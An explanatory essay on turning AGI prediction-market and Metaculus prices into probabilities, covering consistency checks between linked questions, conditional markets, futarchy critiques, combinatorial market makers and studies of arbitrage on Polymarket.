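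Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that few people bet everything they have on a small disagreement. They assumed that traders have logarithmic utility, which means that an extra dollar matters less the richer someone is. A trader with wealth w and belief q then wants to buy

w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts, and a negative number means buying No. The bet grows with the disagreement, so the size of people's beliefs matters as well as which side they are on. Total demand is zero when p equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. With equal budgets, it is the ordinary average. Steven Gjerstad had reached a similar result in 2004. But Bürgi and colleagues note later work by He and Treich, who showed that the result does not hold for other standard utility functions of the same family.

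The reply makes Manski's extremes look unlikely, but it can't prove that a particular price is an average belief. For a forecaster, the better test is how often events at a given price happen. Kalshi's prices match those frequencies fairly well, at least close to settlement, except when they are very high or very low. Weighting by wealth is a bigger concern for markets on AGI, because people who have grown rich from AI may be unusually optimistic about it and have more to bet.

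### What money is worth after AGI

A bet on AGI has a problem that a bet on an election usually doesn't: the event could change the value of the winnings. Let m be the value of an extra dollar to a trader if AGI arrives, compared with its value if it doesn't. A winning Yes contract bought at price p is then worth a gain of (1 − p)m instead of 1 − p, and a trader who gives AGI a probability of q breaks even when

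p = qm / (qm + 1 − q).

Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving before the deadline. A Yes contract is worth 18 cents to the trader if money would be worth half as much after AGI arrives, and 46 cents if it would be worth twice as much.

A Yes payout could be worth less if AGI also makes the trader rich in other ways, for example through shares in AI companies. It could be worth nothing if AGI kills the trader or the exchange can no longer pay. These possibilities push the price below the probability. The payout could be worth more to someone who expects to lose their job to AI, or who could invest the winnings at much higher returns. Such a person might buy Yes as insurance, which pushes the price up.

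The net direction of the effect is unclear, and a forecaster shouldn't add a fixed correction without evidence about who is trading. The effect should be small in markets that resolve on an announcement, because the winners could collect before AGI had changed the economy.

Most of this effect cancels when the prices are used to predict which laboratory will be first. Every laboratory's contract pays only if AGI arrives, so m multiplies all of them equally and changes only their share against "none". If the true probabilities are 20% for Laboratory A, 10% for Laboratory B and 70% for none, and m is one half, the prices are 11.8, 5.9 and 82.4 cents. The prices still imply that A is twice as likely as B to be first, and that A's probability of being first if anyone succeeds is two thirds. The effect does not cancel if the value of money depends on which laboratory wins. Traders who expect to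 survive only if a cautious laboratory wins would pay more for its contract than for a reckless rival's, even if both had the same chance.

### Play money and medians

Manifold's prices need different checks. Because a formula can fill bets there, depth is best measured by how much mana it would take to move the price by a few points. People may be less willing to correct a long-dated price because mana tied up until 2030 can't be used for other bets, but mana has no market interest rate from which to calculate a discount. The value of dollars after AGI hardly matters, since traders aren't betting dollars.

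Corrections for long-shot bias on Kalshi don't necessarily apply to Manifold. They matter least for prices near 50%, such as one The Information reported in late 2025, when Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The bigger concern with such a price is which people chose to trade.

Metaculus forecasts need none of the corrections for trading. The published median gives recent forecasts more weight, but old ones can still affect it, so a forecaster should check how many people have updated since the last important release. Participants have little incentive to update on a question that may stay open until 2075, and they may never learn their score.

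Medians for several candidates also need not add up to 100%. Suppose three people forecast which of laboratories A, B and C will be first. The first person gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, the second gives 30%, 60% and 10%, and the third gives 10%, 10% and 80%. Each person's forecast adds up to 100%, but the medians are 30%, 30% and 10%. Rescaling turns them into 43%, 43% and 14%, even though the average forecast for each laboratory is about one third. C loses the most because two of the three people gave it 10%, and the median stays at 10% however high the third forecast is.

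## Working out what linked questions say about one another

After turning each price into a probability, a forecaster can use the logical links between questions to catch prices that contradict each other and to work out probabilities that no platform publishes. On 3 April 2026, for example, Solflare showed Kalshi's odds on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 at 44%. The chance that at least one company announces AGI before 2030 must be at least as high, because an announcement by OpenAI would count.

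### How two questions can be related

In the table, P(A | B) means the probability of A given that B happens.

| Relation | Constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are the same event | P(A) = P(B) | OpenAI announces AGI by a given date, on Kalshi and on Polymarket |
| A falls within B | P(A) ≤ P(B) | OpenAI announces AGI; any company announces AGI |
| Exclusive parts of a whole | The parts add up to 100% | Each candidate in a first-lab question |
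| A is conditional on B | P(A and B) = P(A \| B) × P(B) | The share price of the first AGI developer, if it has one |
| A and B are only correlated | Only the general limits on P(A and B) | Claude tops a ranking in December; Anthropic builds AGI first |

Odds on the same event should be about the same on different platforms. In late 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI the next year, according to The Information, and the spread between buying and selling prices could explain a gap that small. Questions with similar titles can be about different events. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* can resolve to a company that never builds AGI, so its odds need not match those on Metaculus's first-lab question.

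Deadlines are the simplest case of one event falling within another. Kalshi's April prices for OpenAI announcing AGI rise with the deadline, as they should, from 15% before 2027 to 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These prices imply a 15% chance of an announcement in the rest of 2026, 11% in 2027, 18% in 2028 or 2029, and a 56% chance of none before 2030. If OpenAI has made no announcement by the end of 2027, its implied chance of making one in the next two years is 18/74, or 24%.

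Some questions seem mutually exclusive but may overlap. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus gave an 87% chance that a for-profit corporation would develop the first AGI and an 11% chance that a government project would. Adding the 4% for a university from MaxR's question, which dates from about 2024, brings the total to 102%. These forecasts may still be consistent, because a company working inside a government project might count as both. If the chance of such an overlap is x, the chance that the developer is neither a corporation nor a government project is 2% + x. Since x can range from zero to 11%, that chance is between 2% and 13%, a range that includes the university's 4%.

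These questions also constrain the odds of each lab being first. On 7 June, the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed...* gave Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI a combined 81%. If all three count as for-profit corporations, the 87% chance of a for-profit winner leaves six points for every other company, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories. The provisional estimate gives those companies 13 points and the three leaders 82, which implies a 95% chance of a for-profit winner. A forecaster who keeps that estimate disagrees with Metaculus about governments and universities as well as about OpenAI.

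### When only the separate probabilities are known

Two events can't both happen more often than the less likely one does. If their probabilities add up to more than 100%, they must also overlap by at least the excess. Together, these facts give

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

If the events are independent, the joint probability is P(A) × P(B), but questions about the same race rarely are.

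The lower limit can be informative. On 8 June 2026, Kalshi traders gave a 71% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2030. A day earlier, Metaculus's median date for AGI was December 2032, so its forecasters gave more than a 50% chance that AGI would not exist by 2030. If both were right, there was at least a 21% chance that a company would announce AGI before 2030 and that no system would have passed Metaculus's tests by then. Kalshi traders were partly betting on an announcement of a system that would not pass those tests.

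### OpenAI and any company

When A falls within B, the joint probability is just P(A), so two ordinary prices are enough to give a conditional probability. Kalshi had OpenAI at 44% on 3 April 2026 and any company at 57% on 28 March, both before 2030. OpenAI's chance of announcing AGI, given that some company does, is therefore

0.44 / 0.57 ≈ 77%.

The prices are six days apart, and the contract on any company had an 8-cent spread in April. If its true probability was between 53% and 61%, the answer is between 72% and 83%. Combining that contract's June price of 71% with OpenAI's April price would give 62%, but this would be a mistake because whatever raised the odds for any company may well have raised OpenAI's too.

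The 77% is only an upper limit on OpenAI's chance of announcing first. It includes cases in which Anthropic announces in 2027 and OpenAI follows in 2028. Given only these two prices, OpenAI's chance of being first could be as low as zero, because another company could announce before OpenAI in every case.

A third price would narrow the range. Suppose the chance of a company other than OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 is 40%. The chance that only OpenAI announces would then be 57% − 40% = 17%. The chance that both OpenAI and a rival announce would be 27%, and the chance that only rivals do would be 13%. OpenAI's chance of announcing first would be between 17% and 44%. If it came first in half of the cases where both announce, its chance would be 30.5%, or just over half of the total chance that anyone announces.

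In June, Metaculus gave OpenAI about a 22% chance of building AGI first. This doesn't contradict the 77%, because a company can announce AGI without having built it and the Metaculus question has no 2030 deadline. For example, OpenAI could announce AGI in 2028 with a system that fails Metaculus's tests, and Alphabet could pass them in 2033. Kalshi's contract would then pay on OpenAI, while the Metaculus question would resolve to Alphabet.

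Together, the two forecasts imply a surprisingly high chance, at least 22%, that OpenAI announces AGI without being the first to build it, because they give it a 44% chance of announcing AGI before 2030 but only a 22% chance of ever being first. Such cases would make up at least half of the probability of an announcement before 2030. That is possible, especially given how close OpenAI's president came to claiming AGI in September, but a simpler explanation is that Kalshi's traders rate OpenAI's research more highly than Metaculus's forecasters do.

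### Conditional markets

A conditional market gives P(A | B) directly. If condition B fails, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the stakes. Someone who buys a contract on A at price p neither gains nor loses when B fails, so the expected gain is

P(B) × (P(A | B) − p).

The break-even price is P(A | B), however unlikely B is. But traders have little reason to correct a bad price when B is unlikely. If B has a 10% chance, someone who finds a 10-cent error can expect to earn only a cent from it, and their money may be locked up for years.

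Metaculus has no trades to cancel. As Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains, forecasters answer a "child" question twice, once on the assumption that a "parent" question resolves Yes and once on the assumption that it resolves No. Metaculus scores only the answer whose assumption turns out to be true. In one example, forecasters gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it did not. The overall probability has to be a weighted average of the two:

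P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(A | not B).

An overall forecast of 60% for Alphabet's fall would therefore contradict the pair, whatever Bing's chances were.

A forecaster can also derive a conditional price from ordinary markets. *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides by the economist Robin Hanson, uses the example of war and US troop movements. One claim pays $1 if the troops move and there is a war, and another pays $1 if the troops move, whether or not there is a war. Dividing the price of the first claim by the price of the second gives the probability of war if the troops move.

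This works because the two claims can reproduce a conditional bet. Suppose "war and troops" costs 20 cents and "troops" costs 40 cents. A trader buys one "war and troops" claim and pays for it by selling half a "troops" claim. If the troops don't move, neither claim pays and the trader breaks even. If they move, the trader owes 50 cents and collects $1 if there is a war. The trader has in effect bet on war at 50 cents, with the bet cancelled unless the troops move, and that price equals the ratio of the two claim prices, 20/40.

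*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* proposes four types of share, one for each combination of two possible decisions and two outcomes, in place of trades that are cancelled if a condition isn't met. Traders could then make more use of their holdings, which might encourage them to trade. But the conditional probability is the joint price divided by the price of the condition, so small errors matter more when the condition is unlikely. If the joint price is 2 cents and the condition's price is 5 cents, the conditional probability is 40%, but a one-cent error in the joint price would change that to 20% or 60%.

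### Questions about whoever comes first

Some existing questions are conditional on who builds AGI. Metaculus' *If the first AGI is developed by a publicly traded company* is about whether the winner's shares will have done at least 1.5 times as well as world stock markets between twelve and two months before AGI. In an old, undated copy of the question, 47 forecasters put this at 75%. The condition fails if a private company wins, and the provisional estimate gives OpenAI and Anthropic, both private in September 2026, a combined 61% chance of winning. Anthropic has since filed to go public, so a win by Anthropic could meet the condition.

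The 75% is the probability of a share-price surge if a company is about to build AGI. It is easily confused with the probability that a company with surging shares is about to build AGI, which can be much lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 1% chance of building AGI two months from now, and that its shares would show such a surge in 75% of cases if it were about to succeed and in 10% of cases otherwise. A surge would multiply the odds by 7.5, from 1:99 to 7.5:99, or about a 7% chance.

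Manifold also has a market on whether the company that produces the first AGI will prioritise corrigibility, which means building a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Its probability is an average over the possible winners:

P(winner prioritises corrigibility) = Σ P(laboratory is first) × P(it prioritises corrigibility if first).

If a linked market had a 50% chance of resolving yes if Anthropic were first and a 20% chance if any other organisation were (both figures are invented), raising Anthropic's chance of being first by ten points would raise the market's probability by only three points. The market is therefore a poor guide to who will be first, even though its price depends on each organisation's chance of being first.

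### Why a conditional price need not show an effect

A companion market on Manifold is about whether prioritising corrigible AI will produce safe results. Suppose its traders expected safe results more often from companies that prioritise corrigibility than from those that don't. Corrigibility might be the reason, but cautious companies might both prioritise corrigibility and test their systems more thoroughly, and the testing could account for the whole difference.

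The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, made the same point about a play-money market from 2022. Traders put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Dynomight calculated that the separate prices of the two events implied a 5.4% chance if it didn't. A no-fly zone could start a wider war, but declaring one would also show that NATO's leaders were willing to take risks, and their other decisions might cause the launch.

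*Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the choice of president has no effect on the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. That chance is two in seven whichever candidate someone puts in office, yet it differs depending on which candidate the voters elect. Statisticians write P(A | do(B)) for the probability of A if someone brings B about, to distinguish it from P(A | B), the probability of A given that B happens.

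The same problem could affect a market on whether OpenAI will be first if it pauses training. A pause would delay OpenAI, which should lower its chances. But OpenAI might pause because it has a model so capable that its staff are worried, and traders who thought so would pay more for OpenAI in the conditional market. OpenAI's board would be wrong to conclude from the higher price that pausing helps the company win.

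This matters most for futarchy, Hanson's proposal to make decisions by comparing conditional prices. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that letting the market choose doesn't remove the problem. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads and otherwise always lands tails. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, and the market on the other is cancelled. A is more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for B. If they later learn that B always lands heads, its price rises and they profit. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price falls, its market is cancelled and they get their money back.

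Someone tried a version of this with real traders, revealing the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Before the reveal, traders bid B's price far above A's, as Dynomight had predicted. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in such cases are badly biased. He adds to the example a small chance that the wrong coin gets flipped. If that chance is 5%, buyers of B break even at about 96 cents, far above its true value of 59 cents.

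Hanson replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides. He proposes letting people with inside information trade and announcing the moment of decision just beforehand. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a market before each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve, because a random decision does not depend on hidden information.

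Dynomight also recommends occasional random decisions, but doubts that cleverer payout rules could replace them. Two traders might agree about everything that happens when a market goes ahead and disagree only about what would have happened if a cancelled market had gone ahead. They would value the contract equally under any payout rule that returns their stakes when the market is cancelled, so its price can't reflect their disagreement. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further, arguing that confusing two kinds of market is enough by itself to cripple futarchy.

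Hanson's remedies could work for an organisation that controls its own decision and runs the market on it. Markets on AI laboratories rarely meet those conditions, because the laboratories know far more than the traders and can act at any time. A forecaster should therefore treat the conditional prices in these markets as correlations rather than causal effects. Someone who only wants to predict the winner doesn't need the causal effect. If OpenAI pauses, they need its chance of being first given the pause, including whatever the pause reveals about its models.

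### A false alarm about Metaculus

Some apparent contradictions come from applying the wrong arithmetic. When *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* appeared, Metaculus's median date was April 2026 for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests, and January 2031 for general AI, about 57 months later. Yet the median forecast on a separate Metaculus question was that superintelligent AI would arrive only 26 months after weak AGI.

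As one commenter pointed out, the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Imagine three equally likely futures, with all times in months:

| Future | Weak AGI arrives after | Further wait | General AI arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 81 | 93 |
| 2 | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| 3 | 120 | 26 | 146 |
| **Median** | **36** | **26** | **93** |

The medians for the two arrivals are 57 months apart, but the median wait between them is 26 months. Every row adds up, so a forecaster who believed in these three futures would be coherent, meaning that no set of bets at their odds could guarantee them a loss.

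Unlike medians, average dates can be subtracted to give the average wait between two events, but Metaculus forecasts for these questions have such long tails that the averages are very different from the medians. In July 2025, Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) had a median of 30 months, with a quarter of the probability above 120 months and 12% above 600. Even if each part of the forecast were counted at the lowest value in its range, the average wait would be more than eight years.

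The questions are also about different events. The post treats superintelligence and general AI as the same thing, but Metaculus defines a superintelligent system as one that can match or beat the best humans at any task people could do in 2021. Such a system should pass the tests for general AI, so superintelligence should not arrive before general AI. This makes the short wait more puzzling. A different definition of weak AGI might help to explain it, but the post's writer couldn't tell which definition the question about the wait used.

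A proper test uses the limits on joint probabilities. If weak AGI arrives by some date and superintelligence follows within a certain period, general AI must exist by the end of that period. The probability of general AI by then must be at least the sum of the probabilities of those two events, minus one. With medians alone, that minimum is 50% + 50% − 100%, or zero, so the figures in the post could not have proved a contradiction.

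Quartiles allow a stronger test. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus gave weak AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 1 November 2029, and superintelligence a 50% chance of following within 28.1 months. To be consistent with these figures, its forecast for general AI must give at least a 25% chance of arrival by March 2032. The median date in that forecast was November 2030, which puts the chance by March 2032 above 50%, well over the minimum.

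The apparent gap has also changed over time. The 2025 row comes from a copy of Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Copy | Months between the median dates | Median wait for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The original post | 57 | 26 |
| 30 October 2025 | 68 | 33 |
| 26 October 2026 | 38 | 28 |

The numbers aren't enough to show whether the crowd's forecasts are consistent. In October 2026, 357 people had forecast the wait, compared with about 1,900 for the date of general AI. The smaller group may expect faster progress, and some people may have updated one forecast and forgotten the other.

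### Best-model markets and company valuations

Markets on which company will have the best model are only correlated with the AGI race, even when their titles suggest a closer link. The outcome of Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* depended on its creator's opinion of the models available at the time. In April 2025, its 43 traders gave OpenAI 32%, Google 17% and Anthropic 14%. Manifold's market on which lab would reach AGI first had almost the same odds that month, with OpenAI and Microsoft at 31%, Google at 20% and Anthropic at 16%. A lead eight months away should be easier to predict than one several years away, so the similarity suggests that traders used a general impression of each company for both questions.

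A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to weigh a correlated market, as with a new model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic tops the ranking at the end of 2026 in 60% of the futures in which it builds AGI first, and in 45% of the others. Starting from the provisional 26%, Anthropic's chance of being first would rise to 32% if it topped the ranking and fall to 20% if it didn't.

Until the market settles, the forecaster has a price and not an outcome. The same numbers imply that Anthropic has a 49% chance of topping the ranking. In August 2026, Kalshi's traders put it at 66%. A forecaster who fully accepts their figure should take a weighted average of the two possible results:

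0.66 × 32% + 0.34 × 20% ≈ 28%.

A market with millions of dollars behind it therefore moves the estimate by only two points. Even that may be too much, because the provisional estimate already allows for Anthropic's strong summer.

Results from markets that settle every month can overlap, because a single good model can top the ranking for several months. As with overlapping benchmarks, the forecaster should therefore update Anthropic's odds only once, multiplying them by the ratio of how likely the whole year's results are if Anthropic will be first to how likely they are if it won't. Topping the ranking once multiplies the odds by 60/45, or about 1.33. Applying that factor for twelve months in a row would double count the evidence and raise Anthropic's chance of being first from 26% to 92%.

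Company valuations are harder to use because they depend on so much besides AGI. Suppose being first would add $5 trillion to a company's value. An extra percentage point of probability would then be worth $50 billion, which is 5% of a $1 trillion company but only 1.25% of a $4 trillion one. News about search advertising could easily hide a change that small in Alphabet's shares.

Being first may not be very profitable. The economist Halperin told Roytburg that competition could leave OpenAI and Anthropic "kind of like Uber and Lyft", which make money but are less profitable than Google or Apple. He also expects AGI to raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today and could bring Nvidia's shares down. So an investor who is sure which laboratory will be first may still have no reason to pay more for its shares.

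Share prices are most useful when news about one laboratory affects companies that depend on it to different degrees. After the GPT-6 Astra launch, CoreWeave's shares rose 15% and SoftBank's rose 2%. Both companies depend heavily on OpenAI, so the rises suggest that investors became more optimistic about its prospects. But investors had spent months worrying about CoreWeave's debts, and a healthier OpenAI would make those debts safer whether or not it builds AGI. The rises justify adding about one percentage point to OpenAI's chance of being first, or nothing if the forecaster has already counted Astra's benchmark results.

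## How platforms and traders bring linked markets into line

When someone bets on OpenAI in a first-lab market, its rivals' prices should fall, because only one organisation can be first. On some platforms, software lowers them immediately. On others, the prices stay inconsistent until a trader can profit from correcting them, and on AGI questions the profit is often too small to be worth the wait.

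### A formula that keeps one question consistent

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, described a program that always offers to trade, so nobody has to find a person with the opposite view. Let qᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome i that the program has sold, and let b be a constant. The program keeps track of a cost function,

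C = b ln(Σ e^(qᵢ/b)),

and charges each trader the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of outcome i at any moment is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / Σ e^(qⱼ/b),

so the prices always add up to one.

Suppose a market opens at the provisional estimate, with OpenAI at 35 cents, Anthropic at 26, Google at 21 and everyone else at 18, and that b is 100. A trader buys 40.5 contracts on Google. The trader pays the resulting increase in C, which is $9.98, or an average of 24.6 cents per contract, and Google's price rises to 28.5 cents. OpenAI falls to 31.7 cents, Anthropic to 23.5 and everyone else to 16.3, although nobody has sold those contracts.

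These numbers match the four from Bayes' rule for Google's unexpectedly good release, because buying b × ln 1.5 contracts on an outcome multiplies its odds by 1.5 and leaves the other outcomes in the same proportions. The formula therefore treats a purchase as evidence about one candidate but not about how its rivals compare with each other.

A trader who is right to think that Google's chance is 28.5% expects to make about $1.57 on the trade, which the program's sponsor pays. The sponsor's loss can't exceed b × ln(1/p), where p is the winner's opening price. In the example, the most the sponsor can lose is $171, if an organisation outside the three leaders wins. A larger b lets people trade more without moving the price as far, but it also raises the possible loss. For a question with few traders, like the one on which lab will be first, sponsoring the program is a cheap way to get a usable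 price.

### One trade that moves every related price

In a combinatorial market, the same formula covers several questions by setting a price for every combination of answers. Kalshi's spring 2026 prices, for example, imply a 44% chance that OpenAI announces AGI before 2030, a 13% chance that only other companies do and a 43% chance that nobody does.

If a trader buys OpenAI until its odds have risen by half, the probabilities become 54.1% for OpenAI, 10.7% for another company and 35.2% for no company. The price of "any company" rises from 57% to 64.8%, even though nobody has traded it directly. On Kalshi, where "OpenAI" and "any company" are separate contracts, the "any company" price would have stayed at 57%, and a slightly larger purchase would have priced an AGI announcement by OpenAI as more likely than one by any company, including OpenAI.

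A trader who knows a lot about OpenAI's press office but nothing about AI progress may want to move OpenAI's price without moving the price of "any company". They can do this by betting on OpenAI on the condition that some company makes an announcement. Raising those odds by half takes OpenAI's conditional chance from 77% to 84% and its overall chance from 44% to 47.6%, while "any company" stays at 57%. Hanson proved that, with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic formula keeps the probability of the condition unchanged when someone makes such a bet. He also showed that, for a given b, covering every combination costs the sponsor no more than covering the separate questions, though it takes more computing.

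### Why exact prices become hard to compute

Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million combinations of answers. The 63 games of a 64-team knockout tournament have 2⁶³, or about nine quintillion. Exact pricing in such markets is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting every solution to a difficult puzzle, and nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. A market maker can approximate the prices instead, but Hanson (2003) warned in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that errors in calculating the probabilities could turn the market maker into a "money pump" that pays anyone who finds those errors.

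One solution is to run simple separate markets and correct their prices afterwards. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier method by Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, which gives the software a list of linear rules that the prices must obey. If a trade breaks a rule, the software carries out the arbitrage itself, buying underpriced contracts and selling overpriced ones until the rule holds again. This is fast, but it catches only contradictions that break a listed rule.

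Some contradictions are easy to overlook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traders put a 70% chance on each of three statements: OpenAI reaches AGI before Anthropic, Anthropic before Google, and Google before OpenAI. Any two of these can be true together, so checking them in pairs reveals no contradiction. But the three can't all be true, so someone who buys No on each for 30 cents pays 90 cents and is certain to collect at least a dollar.

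Kroer and colleagues aimed to remove every inconsistency between linked prices. Their program describes every set of payments that could happen, finds the coherent prices closest to the current ones, and moves the market to them. They tested it on 88,000 trades in 5,000 contracts from Yahoo's market on the 2010 US college basketball tournament. Once the full calculation was fast enough to be practical, it gave more accurate prices than the list of rules. Even when it was too slow, its first step, which works out which contracts the finished games have already decided, improved on the older method.

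AGI questions are far easier than this. Suppose there are four candidates, ten possible arrival years and a yes-or-no question for each of four laboratories on whether it announces AGI before 2030. That makes 4 × 10 × 16 = 640 combinations, which a laptop can handle instantly. The prices contradict one another because no platform has connected the questions.

### DAGGRE and SciCast

Hanson and his colleagues at George Mason University built two public markets that did connect their questions, both funded by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. DAGGRE covered world events and ran from September 2011 to May 2013. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports that DAGGRE had about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month. It paid users $3,000 a month, but the payments didn't depend on how well they forecast.

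DAGGRE avoided the computing problem by limiting how its questions could be linked. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (2012) describes the general idea of storing prices as a map of which questions directly depend on which. If 63 yes-or-no questions form a tree, so that each depends directly on at most one other, 125 probabilities are enough to describe all nine quintillion combinations of answers. Hanson reported in *Announcing*, on Overcoming Bias, that DAGGRE could calculate exact prices as long as its map was close to a tree.

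SciCast, DAGGRE's successor, covered science and technology, and the team rewrote the software to support ten times as many users and questions. Before the launch, planned for about November 2013, they expected around 1,000 questions and 3,000 users a month, and did not plan to pay users. DAGGRE had 300 monthly users, about three times the number of people who have ever forecast on Metaculus's first-lab question, so a combinatorial market on AGI would not need a huge crowd. But usage figures don't measure whether connecting the questions improved the forecasts, which matters more to a forecaster than whether the software worked.

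### What Manifold and Polymarket correct automatically

The large platforms have adopted only part of this. When a Manifold multiple-choice market allows a single winner, the site keeps the answers' probabilities at a total of 100%, so buying one answer lowers the rest. But if two users each create a market on who will reach AGI first, the site does nothing to keep the two markets consistent. Traders sometimes do this themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) reports that many of Manifold's bots earn their mana from dull technical work such as arbitrage between nearly identical markets.

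Polymarket gives each candidate its own contract and lets traders convert one set of contracts into another. The table shows what a trader collects if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is first, assuming that one of the three will be.

| First laboratory | No on OpenAI | No on Anthropic | Both No contracts | $1 plus Yes on Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Anthropic | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
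| Google | $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

The last two columns are identical, so Polymarket can safely exchange the two No contracts for a dollar and a Yes on Google. With invented prices of 40 cents for OpenAI, 32 for Anthropic and 31 for Google, the total is 103 cents. A trader buys No on OpenAI for 60 cents and No on Anthropic for 68, converts them, and sells the Yes on Google for 31. The trader has paid $1.28 and received $1.31, and can repeat the trade immediately with the same money. Each round pushes the total back towards a dollar.

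The conversion works only if the list covers every possible winner. If Meta were first, the two No contracts would be worth $2, but the dollar and the Yes on Google would together be worth only $1. A real market on which lab will be first would therefore need contracts for "another organisation" and "none".

Polymarket doesn't offer the reverse conversion, from Yes contracts to No contracts. If the three Yes prices add up to only 97 cents, a trader can buy all three and be certain of a dollar, but has to wait until the question settles. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) presents a prototype of the missing conversion and finds that it would cost little more to run than the existing one. The obstacle is that Polymarket's lists can include inactive placeholders. A No contract on a placeholder is effectively worth a dollar, so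 converting Yes contracts into a set that included one would give money away. A question about which lab will be first might well need placeholders for companies that haven't been founded yet.

Linked prices can be consistent and still wrong. Prices of 90, 5 and 5 cents add up to a dollar, so they leave no arbitrage profit, even if they are far from each organisation's actual chance of reaching AGI first.

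### How much traders earn from inconsistent prices

Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated how much traders had made from contradictory prices on Polymarket. They studied markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025, which contained 17,218 Yes-or-No contracts. They searched 86 million bids for trades that together locked in a profit, and counted such trades as a single strategy if one user made them within about an hour.

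Traders made an estimated $39.6 million from mismatched prices. About $10.6 million came from mismatches between Yes and No on the same contract, and about $29 million from mismatches between rival outcomes within one question. Mismatches between separate but linked questions brought in about $95,000, or about 0.25% of the total. The ten most successful accounts made about a fifth of the total, and the top one made $2 million from 4,049 transactions.

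The figure for separate questions is low partly because Saguillo and colleagues found few links. They had a language model compare questions with the same topic and end date. Of 46,360 pairs about the US election, the model marked 1,576 as dependent, and 13 remained after an automatic check and a manual review. Their search would have missed most of the links between AGI questions. "Before 2028" and "before 2030" have different end dates, so they wouldn't have been compared. "OpenAI" falling within "any company" doesn't fit their definition, which requires groups of outcomes in the two markets to be true or false together. The true profit from linked questions was probably higher than $95,000, though it would have to be many times higher to be significant compared with the rest.

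Gebele and colleagues applied a stricter test to 32,702 Polymarket events and 259 million trades. They counted a profit only if a trader bought No contracts and converted them within about ten seconds, or completed a full set of outcomes within ten minutes. They found $1.12 million in profit, with $1.086 million from conversions and $32,000 from sets that pay at settlement. For the year that Saguillo and colleagues had studied, they found $291,424.

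That is about a hundredth of the $29 million, and most of the difference comes from what the two teams counted. A trader who buys OpenAI at noon and Anthropic 50 minutes later may end up with a guaranteed profit, but could have lost money in between. Saguillo and colleagues also estimated the cost of unlikely outcomes that traders had left out, whereas the stricter test required the whole set. Gebele and colleagues excluded mismatches between Yes and No on one contract because Polymarket treats them as two views of the same order book. In a week of data from May 2026, they found 20 such mismatches, all apparently glitches in the data feed. Gebele and colleagues' figure is the better estimate of riskless profit, and the larger figure is closer to what quick traders earned by taking small risks.

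Gebele and colleagues also replayed complete order books for a sample of hours in April and May 2026, looking for uncorrected prices that would have given a profit after fees for the quantities on offer. They found 2,098 episodes in which the Yes contracts were too cheap, which conversion can't fix, and only 36 in which the No contracts were too cheap. More than half of the episodes whose length they examined lasted at least 50 minutes. Among the shorter ones with cheap Yes contracts, the median length was 16 seconds.

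Traders quickly correct a contradiction between linked markets when they can get their money back at once, but often leave it when they can't. The median profit on a conversion was about a dollar until July 2024, but competition had reduced it to about eight cents by early 2026.

### Gaps between platforms

Prices on different exchanges are harder to bring together because no exchange accepts another's contracts. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, collected 102,275 non-sports events from ten real-money platforms, covering 2018 to August 2025. For each event, software picked the 20 most similar listings on other platforms, and a language model compared the rules. About 6% of events had a logical link to an event on another platform, because the two were the same, one fell within the other, or one helped to complete a set of outcomes.

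On the seven platforms with good enough price data, prices typically differed between platforms by 2% to 4% after trading costs, even in the most active markets. The same platform usually had the higher price for most of the time both markets were open, so delays in reacting to news don't fully explain the gaps.

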